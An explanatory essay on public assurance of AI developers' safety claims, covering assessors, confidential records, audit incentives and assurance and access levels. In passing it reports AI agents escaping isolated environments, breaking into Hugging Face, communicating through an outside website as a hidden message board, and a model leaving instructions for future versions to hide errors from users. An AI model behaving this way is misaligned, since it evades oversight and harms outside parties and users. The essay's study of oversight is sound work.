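# Public Assurance of AI Systems: Credible Findings from Confidential Records

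## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance is the practice of checking, for people outside an AI company, whether the company's claims about its systems are true. An assurance is a reasoned statement by someone other than the developer about how far the evidence supports a claim, written for readers who cannot check the claim themselves. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and holds the records about it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. AI assurance resembles financial auditing, in which an accountant examines a company's private books and publishes an opinion that shareholders can use, but it is much newer. Most of the important arrangements date from 2026, and people in the field still use its basic terms in different ways.

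A developer might claim that its monitoring covers all internal AI agents. An AI agent is a system that works through a long task, such as writing code or running experiments, without a person approving each step. Developers run many agents on their own computers, often using models they have not released. Monitoring is software, usually built around another AI model, that reads what the agents do and alerts staff to anything suspicious. If it covers every agent, staff have a fair chance of catching one that misbehaves inside the company. People outside the company would not know if the claim were false and some agents ran unmonitored.

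### The three parties

ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's international standard for assurance work, requires three parties: one responsible for what is examined, a practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the result. In AI assurance, these are the developer, the assessor and the public.

The developer makes the claim, and may word it loosely. "Covers" could mean that the company keeps a log of every agent's actions, that a monitor reads every log, or that somebody can stop the agent in time. "All" may or may not include an agent that an engineer starts for an afternoon's experiment, or one that has escaped the environment where it should be running. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped the environments that should have isolated them over several months of 2026. Before anyone can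 examine the claim, somebody has to state it precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.

The assessor is any outside person or body that examines the developer's systems, practices or records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the word "auditor" and describes the job as verifying developers' safety and security claims, and judging their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. To check the monitoring claim, an assessor would probably start with a list of every agent that ran in a given month. The list should come from a source other than the monitoring system, such as the job logs of the company's computing cluster. Comparing it with the list of agents that the monitor read would show whether any were missed. The assessor would then test the monitor on examples of bad behaviour, and ask engineers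 whether they know of a way to launch an agent that bypasses it. The work ends with a public finding, which is the published conclusion together with its grounds, limits and scope. The scope is the systems, period, questions and kinds of evidence that the work covered.

The public is everyone who has to rely on the assessor's finding. It includes the users, policymakers, investors and insurers that Brundage and colleagues list, as well as people who never use an AI system but bear some of its risks. None of these people can rerun the assessor's work.

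Assurance requires all three parties. A developer's own safety team may do excellent work on the monitor, but the developer is then checking itself. A consultant who reports only to management leaves the public out. Goodfire's work with OpenAI is a borderline case. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, began working inside OpenAI in late 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explained that Goodfire's analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This work may well make the models safer, but it is assurance only to the extent that the published part lets outsiders judge a claim.

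### How assurance differs from other scrutiny

A reader would learn quite different things about the monitoring claim from testing, an audit and an evaluation, though journalists and companies often use the three terms interchangeably.

In model testing, researchers put questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others look for bad behaviour. A tester could have a model attempt forbidden actions while the monitor is running and count how many the monitor misses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a similar exercise from October 2026, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Results like these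 show how well a monitor works where it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere, as the word "all" in the claim requires. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

A transparency report is the developer's own account. The most common kind is the system card, a document about a new model that usually includes some test results. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) picks out that line as the important one. A developer could, for example, write forty pages about its monitoring system without mentioning that one team's agents run outside it.

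Certification is a judgment about whether something meets a published standard. A company can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers procedures for managing AI risk, so a company could honestly hold one while some of its agents went unmonitored. Certifying monitoring coverage would require an agreed standard for it. Even for tests of dangerous capabilities, which people have worked on for longer, the industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) noted a lack of technical standards.

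A regulator has legal powers that an invited assessor lacks, such as demanding documents and imposing penalties. But the regulator assesses whether a company broke a rule, so its findings depend on what the rules require. California requires developers to report "critical" AI incidents, but the threshold is so high that NPR found OpenAI's 2026 incidents fell below it. A developer whose monitoring has gaps might not be breaking any law.

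Incident investigation works backwards from something that went wrong. METR published one such study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August 2026, after three researchers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises looking mostly at a single week in July. Such an investigation can disprove the monitoring claim by finding one unmonitored agent, but it can't establish the claim, because finding none in one week and one group of agents is only weak evidence about other weeks and other agents.

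An assessor may use all of these as evidence. The work is assurance because the assessor starts from the claim, asks what would have to be true for it to hold, and reports the answer to people outside.

### What the records are, and why outsiders cannot see them

Almost all the evidence that bears on the monitoring claim is in confidential records, which an assessor or regulator may see but nobody publishes. OpenAI's list of what it opens to assessors, quoted by ITPro, includes model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. For one assessment, it added records of interventions in training and of behaviour its monitors had flagged, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Brundage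 and colleagues would add information on how computing power is allocated and governance records, which show who decided what.

A message to a colleague in the company's internal chat may be the only record that an engineer once switched the monitor off because it slowed down a training run. None of the outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can read its internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, effectively called this a glaring omission in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

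Developers have several reasons for keeping such records closed, some better than others. Logs can contain customers' data or legally privileged advice. Code and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Details of a safeguard can help someone trying to get round it. Often more than one reason applies to the same record. In November 2026, Anthropic removed material from a METR report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and also raised a safety concern, because they could show other companies how to go faster. In the statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check.

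Publishing every record would not settle the matter, because many of the details need expert judgement to interpret, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A member of the public with a million agent transcripts would still need someone to read them. Developers currently disclose far less than that. Alexander Meinke, head of research at the assessor Apollo Research, said in September 2026 that outsiders were relying on developers to investigate their own agents thoroughly and report honestly, and that recent incidents showed developers were doing neither.

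### Who does the work

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that by his estimate the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose first task inside OpenAI is to examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Redwood Research focuses on the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, and often works with METR.

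Commercial assessors entered the field later, with more money. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads a team of evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into such work over five years.

In government, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and safeguards by agreement with developers. These agreements don't give either body a regulator's powers. Bodies such as US state authorities have those powers, and more than 15 state authorities opened investigations into OpenAI in 2026. NPR reported that autumn that no law requires a developer to submit to outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers.

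### From verifiable claims to embedded assessors

The idea of AI assurance is older than the institutions that now provide it. In April 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* after observing that AI developers were making promises nobody could check. The paper proposed ways to turn promises into verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. Its proposals included third-party auditing, rewards for people who find flaws, and a shared record of AI incidents.

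Most of the work that followed was voluntary model testing. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of its models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models, and a year later the institutes published joint results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American institute found two previously unknown security holes that year in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack on them that worked about half the time.

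But testing a model doesn't reveal whether the company keeps its other commitments. In November 2024, Amodei told a summit in San Francisco that companies had adopted safety plans but nothing verified that they followed them: "They just said they will" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models*, 2024). By January 2026, Brundage and a new group of co-authors had written a fuller plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*. It proposes that auditors examine whole companies, and it grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence they can support.

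Events then moved faster than the plan. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, one leading about 700 others, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Other researchers later traced a probably separate group of OpenAI agents to a German website that the agents had been using as a message board since May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about this and never disclosed it. The concern now extended beyond what a released model might do in a customer's hands to what agents were doing inside a company and whether the company would disclose it.

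The response came on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Amodei cited bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The essay gives only the month, but LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reproduced his accompanying post with its date, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* gives the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X within hours that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that "we will do the same"; an NPR story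 updated early that afternoon included his reply. His pledge was a few sentences long and, unlike Amodei's, did not describe what the evaluators would do.

In an embedded assessment, outside staff work within the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for this kind of assessment on 18 September, and acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

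OpenAI took longer and offered less. Late in September it described four kinds of outside assessment that it would allow, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarised. They cover dangerous capabilities, critical safeguards, serious incidents of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Boise State Public Radio reported complaints from researchers about narrow scopes and lists of pre-approved employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, but the critics are right that the first phase falls short of "employee-like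 access".

The monitoring claim gives a more practical measure. Apollo is to examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI and METR have also discussed a broader assessment of the monitors but had not yet agreed on its scope. thezvi objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could complete all four without counting the unmonitored agents.

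All of this remains voluntary, including the outside assessments that leading developers accepted in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that Congress write embedded evaluators into law.

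## Why anyone should believe a finding they cannot check

Suppose one of these assessors reports that the developer's monitoring covers all internal agents. A reader has to decide whether to believe the report without ever seeing the job logs or hearing the engineers' answers. There can be good reasons to believe it, but they are indirect. They concern how the assessor worked, what it would have published if the answer had been no, and whether anybody could have caught a mistake.

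### Trust and trustworthiness

An audit is worth having if it gives people reasons to trust those who are trustworthy and to refuse trust to those who are not. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture given in March 2009 during the banking crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common view that audits exist to increase trust. Trust is an attitude people hold towards a person or institution, whose trustworthiness is a separate matter, and trust is good for those who give it only when the recipient is trustworthy. Trust can be misplaced, as when Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with billions, and so can mistrust, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine, which would have protected their children.

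Trust is much easier to measure than trustworthiness. In 2007 Ipsos MORI found that 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but such a poll can't show which doctors deserve trust, and untrustworthy people take care to hide the evidence. O'Neill thought that someone judging a stranger's claim needs evidence of the stranger's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Audit can supply some of this evidence indirectly. Separately, it gives the institution a reason to behave well, and she thought many systems of accountability did this better than they informed the public, though some did neither. Decades of tougher accountability had coincided with falling trust, and she was astonished at how little anyone had investigated why.

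*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the British government, examines what people rely on in practice when they cannot check a finding themselves. Thirty-five people each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. None had heard of "AI assurance", though they quickly compared it to car safety tests and school inspections. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and did not believe that a company with profits at stake could check its own product. Most were satisfied to hear that a product was "certified", but the phrase "trusted third party" was unpopular, and one man called it "a bit wishy-washy". Their trust also depended on the type of product. They trusted face recognition on their phones without knowing how anyone had tested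 it, while safety testing did not persuade many of them to get into a driverless car.

A sample of thirty-five people is too small to show what share of the public holds any of these views. Two years before the incidents of 2026, the researchers also asked only about consumer products and services, not about agents running inside a developer. Still, one result is uncomfortable, because if a badge is enough for most people, a certificate for good paperwork may reassure them as much as one that took months of investigation. An experiment could test this by showing people findings from deep and shallow assessments and measuring whether they trust the deep ones more.

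### The argument in six premises

The case for relying on a confidential assessment has six premises:

1. The public needs to know whether developers' safety claims hold.
2. Some of the evidence is rightly confidential.
3. An assessor can see enough of that evidence.
4. The assessor would report bad news.
5. The published finding conveys the result faithfully.
6. People can challenge errors, and findings lead to action.

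A reader needs all six. An honest assessor who saw too little is not much more use than a well-informed one who keeps quiet.

The public needs a reliable answer about whether a developer's monitoring works, even if it doesn't need to see the logs. Thinks Insight & Strategy concluded from the focus groups that people generally neither want nor need detailed information before they trust an AI system, so perhaps it would be enough for a regulator to know. But the participants who showed no interest in the details assumed that somebody had done the checks, and that assumption is only safe if somebody has. People also can't opt out of the consequences when a developer's agents break into other companies' systems, whereas they can refuse to ride in a driverless car. And as voters, they have a say in how much freedom developers get.

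Confidentiality is harder to defend. If developers published their monitoring logs, test results and incident reports, thousands of people could search them for faults, and nobody would have to take an assessor's word. Secrecy meant to protect the public can also spare a company embarrassment, and *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, insists on separating those two purposes. On this view, assessors are a poor substitute for publication, and inviting them in gives developers an excuse to keep everything else closed.

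This is right about much of what developers now withhold. Even Brundage and colleagues, who advocate confidential auditing, think companies could and should publish more. They point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative result. A developer could often disclose both without giving away a secret.

But publication alone isn't enough. Some records would help an attacker, and developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Someone also has to establish that the published records are complete. A reader could go through every published transcript without learning that the developer left out one team's runs, which are the ones that matter for the monitoring claim. Records that only an expert can interpret may not earn trust either. O'Neill's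 example was the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding. She thought doctors would earn more trust with a simple, honest explanation.

Publication and assessment can be combined. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, recommended both independent evaluations and standard disclosures in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). It also said auditors should show their work, including their choice of methods, so that others could evaluate the auditors. It seems sensible to publish whatever is safe, and to have assessors examine the rest and check that nothing is missing.

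### Seeing enough, and saying so

The developer largely decides whether the assessor sees enough. This is the main complaint of *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

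Assessors can be short of time as well as access. OpenAI initially gave the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in only two days on site, and later extended this to six. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The tools may improve, but so will the systems under assessment, and Jacek Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

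Limited access weakens favourable findings far more than unfavourable ones, because it is much easier to find one unmonitored agent than to rule one out. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose reflect this, since an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, then, a favourable finding depends on the assumption that the developer did not set out to fool the assessor, and a clean report is not a good reason to stop suspecting that it did.

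An assessor who sees a problem might not report it. Assessors probably want developers to invite them back, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

There is some evidence that assessors will criticize companies they depend on. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR depends on Anthropic for access but published the review anyway. This is a good sign, but METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment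 for its assessments, and it was criticizing an argument. Reporting that staff had secretly switched off a safeguard would be a harder test of an assessor's independence. Readers also cannot count the cases in which an assessor kept quiet.

### From the assessor to the reader

The published finding may differ from the assessor's conclusion. The developer may have removed passages, as Anthropic did with METR's report in November 2026. Simplification can also distort a result. O'Neill's example is school league tables, which parents find easy to read because the tables count a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other. Treating passes as equal goes well beyond the evidence. A one-line verdict of "monitoring adequate" would be just as easy to read and would hide as much detail.

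Assessors have found partial remedies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could judge whether the redactions would mislead anyone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo reports that it could not see a certain kind of record, readers can give the finding less weight. These arrangements help readers interpret published findings, but they help less if the developer can block publication.

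The last premise concerns what happens after a finding is made. "There's no route to question if you need to challenge something," one man in the British focus groups complained. Someone who doubts a finding about confidential records usually has no evidence to cite. And as long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can ignore a damning report.

Results so far are modestly encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the update. Outsiders could at least see how METR's view had changed. Brundage and colleagues also cite safety problems that British and American government testers found in models before release, and that developers then addressed. But developers acted on those findings by choice, METR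 and the government testers had access that the public does not, and a sceptical outsider can still do very little to force a second look.

### Audits as rituals

All of this can go smoothly and change nothing. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when it spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He argued that many audits had become "rituals of verification", a phrase he used as the book's subtitle. Auditors who cannot easily inspect the work inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to keep a system that auditors can inspect, and everyone comes away reassured, whether or not the work has improved.

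This could happen with the monitoring claim. An assessor could honestly confirm that the developer has a written monitoring policy, a named officer and minutes from a monthly review meeting, yet learn almost nothing about whether the claim is true. An engineer might launch forty agents outside the monitored system that Friday, and none of those checks would reveal it.

Power's charge is strongest against an audit that almost nobody could fail, such as a check that minutes exist, because any competent company can produce them. Comparing the computing cluster's job logs with the list of monitored agents is a more serious test because it can produce a number that reflects badly on the company. So a reader can ask what result would have led to a bad report, and how often this assessor has issued one. But once developers know which comparison is coming, they will prepare for it, and in a few years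 it may become a formality. Assessors will have to keep changing their tests, and choose some without telling the developer in advance.

### What a clean report is worth

Readers can learn a lot from a thorough assessor's clean report without seeing the records. Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers have a serious flaw, such as large gaps in their monitoring, and that the assessor examines all 100. It flags 90% of the flawed developers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so it passes 2 of the 20 flawed developers and 72 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 74 clean reports, 2 are wrong. A reader who began with a 20% estimate that a developer had a serious flaw should therefore lower it to 2/74, or 2.7%, after a clean report.

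Suppose a weak assessor flags only 30% of flaws but never raises a false alarm. It passes 14 flawed developers and all 80 sound ones, so a developer with a clean report has a 14.9% chance of being flawed. The table adds two more assessors. One is thorough but timid, and turns half of its flags into clean reports. The other treats the assessment as pure ritual and passes everyone.

| Assessor | Flawed developers passed (of 20) | Sound developers passed (of 80) | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
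|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Thorough but timid | 11 | 76 | 12.6% |
| Weak, no false alarms | 14 | 80 | 14.9% |
| Ritual | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The timid assessor knows nearly everything the thorough one knows, but its timidity makes its clean reports worth little more than the weak assessor's.

The weak assessor may well have the better reputation, because it has never accused a sound developer, while 8 of the thorough assessor's 26 flags are mistakes. Developers would prefer the weak assessor, and an assessor that worries about losing access may become more like it, demanding something close to proof before it flags anything. But readers who mostly see clean reports should care more about the flaws an assessor misses than about its false accusations.

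All these figures are invented, and the assumed share of developers with the flaw matters as much as the assessor's skill. If half of all developers had the flaw, a clean report from the thorough assessor would still leave a 10% chance that the developer had it. To estimate an assessor's real miss rate, someone could hide known flaws in a set of records and count how many the assessor misses.

### Announcing assessments in advance

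So far every report has reached the public. Suppose instead that developers can quietly suppress any flagged report from the thorough assessor, and always do. The public sees 74 clean reports and nothing about the other 26 developers. If people know that all 100 assessments had begun, they can infer that the 26 missing reports were flagged. Of those 26 developers, 18 (69%) have the flaw. Readers would have reached the same figure from the flagged reports, so suppressing them gained the developers nothing.

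A developer can bury a bad result without raising suspicion if nobody else knew that the assessment had begun. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers commission an assessment in private, and 26 of them bury a bad result. Outsiders cannot distinguish those 26 from the 900 that were never assessed. Of these 926 developers, 198, or 21%, have the flaw, so readers who see no published result learn almost nothing about whether a developer has it.

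Private assessments make clean reports less reliable as well. A developer could hire up to three thorough assessors in turn and publish only the first clean report. If the assessors make their mistakes independently, a flawed developer's chance of obtaining a clean report rises from 10% to 27%, and the chance that a developer with a published clean report is flawed rises from 2.7% to about 6%.

Developers and assessors should therefore announce an assessment before it begins, and say who will examine which claim and when the report is due. The pilots at OpenAI come reasonably close to this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, set out what Transluce planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. Three days later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named all four assessors.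 Apollo Research gave the size of its team, the length of its stay and the questions it would investigate, so people will know to ask why if nothing from Apollo has appeared by the summer of 2027.

A public register would make missing reports easier to spot. NTIA proposed a national registry of "disclosable" AI audits, but a list of reports that companies are willing to disclose would leave out the suppressed ones. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they enrol patients, partly so that unwelcome results can't vanish, and AI assessors could likewise register each assessment before they start it.

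Silence can have innocent causes. The work may run late, or the developer may need time to fix a security hole before anyone describes it, and OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure periods. The 69% figure assumes that silence always means a bad result. That assumption would be more reasonable if there were a firm deadline and the assessor had a duty to announce when work stops early. A contract that let the developer end an assessment silently would defeat the purpose. Sound developers would also have a reason to publish false alarms with a rebuttal, since readers would otherwise count them among the 69%. The rule doesn't apply to a developer who foresees all this and declines to be assessed.

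## How deeply the assessor can look

An assessor can announce its work in advance and publish on the promised day after seeing very little of the confidential evidence. The third premise was that an assessor can see enough of it. How much is enough depends on how strong a conclusion the assessor wants to publish, and accountants distinguish two levels of strength.

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who gives reasonable assurance does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is correct in all material respects. Information is material if leaving it out could change a reasonable reader's conclusion. The audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, often little more than questioning managers and checking that the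 figures are consistent, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, since auditors work from samples and a careful fraud can deceive them.

Limited assurance of a developer's claim that its monitoring covers all internal agents might mean that the assessor questions the team that runs the monitor and reports no sign of an unmonitored agent. The assessor would have reported the same thing if hundreds of agents had been unmonitored.

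Reasonable assurance would require the job logs and a sample that the assessor draws itself. Suppose 10,000 agents ran last month and the assessor checks 300 of them at random. If 100 agents ran unmonitored, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 40 did, the sample would miss them all about 30% of the time. A larger sample would miss them less often, but no sample can find agents that are missing from the list it was drawn from. To find those, the assessor needs a second list from somewhere else in the company.

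### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much a reader has to assume to trust its conclusion. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company, so the conclusion is mainly about that system. In January 2026, this was the highest level reached in practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

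For the companies closest to the state of the art, the near-term goal was AAL-2. Here the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Higher up, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes. By AAL-4 the work has become continuous, and the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Applied to the monitoring claim, the levels might work out like this:

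| Level | What the assessor does | What readers take on the developer's word | What the finding could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a limited period | That the system is typical and the documents are accurate | The monitor caught most of the bad behaviour we staged |
| AAL-2 | Examines records and staff across the company | That the records are genuine and complete | According to the records, the monitor covered all agents |
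| AAL-3 | Checks the records themselves against other evidence | That nobody mounted an elaborate deception | The monitor covered all agents, unless someone went to great lengths to fool us |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously | Nothing important | The monitor covers all agents, and the developer could not have hidden an exception |

Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The technical difficulty is that a developer running the computing cluster also controls its logs, so an assessor who wants to rule out deception needs evidence the developer could not have edited, perhaps from the chips or from the cluster's electricity use. Methods for collecting such evidence are still mostly at the research stage. The organisational difficulty is that continuous verification would need experts at every leading developer all the time, in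 a field of a few dozen organisations.

Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion from a one-off audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their systems so often. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. For instance, a finding about monitoring might lapse when the developer introduces a new way of launching agents.

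### What each kind of access can rule out

With the most basic access, the assessor sends questions to a model through its interface and reads the answers. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol largely in this way in June. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and written answers to a questionnaire about the company's key claims. Such tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it isn't, because the assessor may not have found the right question. If the assessor has only the commercial product, guardrails may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for statistical analysis.

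Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They help an assessor tell whether a model that failed a test was unable to do the task, refused it or held back. They may also show that the model realised it was being tested. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so clean traces are weaker evidence than they look. One of Apollo's questions at OpenAI is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all.

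Checkpoints let an assessor examine earlier versions of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In another case, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A final model that behaves well may never have misbehaved, or it may have learned when to stop. A series of checkpoints gives an assessor some chance of telling which, and the training data and rewards can show whether training encouraged the bad behaviour.

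An assessor with access to a model's internals can examine the numerical activity inside the network and train the model further to see whether a hidden ability comes out. This search is more robust than one that relies only on questions. But it can't show whether monitoring covers every agent, because that depends on what the company does with the model.

To find and explain unmonitored agent runs, an assessor needs access to the company's code, logs, staff and governance records. With the code, the assessor can trace each route by which an engineer can launch an agent and check that the monitor attaches to it. This would rule out a gap in the official system, but not an engineer's private workaround, which might appear only in the logs. Staff may mention the workaround in interviews before anyone thinks to look for it. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale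 told NPR in a report that Boise State Public Radio carried. But an assessor can't rule out a problem just because nobody mentioned one in an interview. Governance records would help establish whether an unmonitored run was an oversight or a decision, and how senior the decision-maker was.

### Access levels and security risks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and gets minimal information about it. AL2 adds a limited view of the internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. The paper suggests AL1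 for a minor update to an existing model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step-change or when the decision to release depends on the result.

The assessment scheme matches AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", which is a low standard. Assessors also get little time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in the scheme take more than 20 working days.

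An AL describes what the evaluator receives, while an AAL, despite the similar name, describes how far readers can rely on the conclusion. An evaluator with AL3 access to a model might still provide only AAL-1 assurance if it had to take the company's word for how staff use the model.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Some interfaces return the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and an outsider can use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who can retrain a model and probe its safety filters learns how to get around them. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Staff also have to supervise visitors, and they may not have the time.

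*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. For six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure, its matrix gives indicative severity ratings for seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists after it should have ended. The report also pairs the risks with safeguards and assigns these to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project, and some of the 39 experts who took part in its workshops and consultations came from AI developers. The ratings are based on these experts' informed judgements rather than on measurements of how often evaluators leak. Still, a developer that refuses a request on security grounds could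 use the matrix to specify the risk and explain why no safeguard would be enough.

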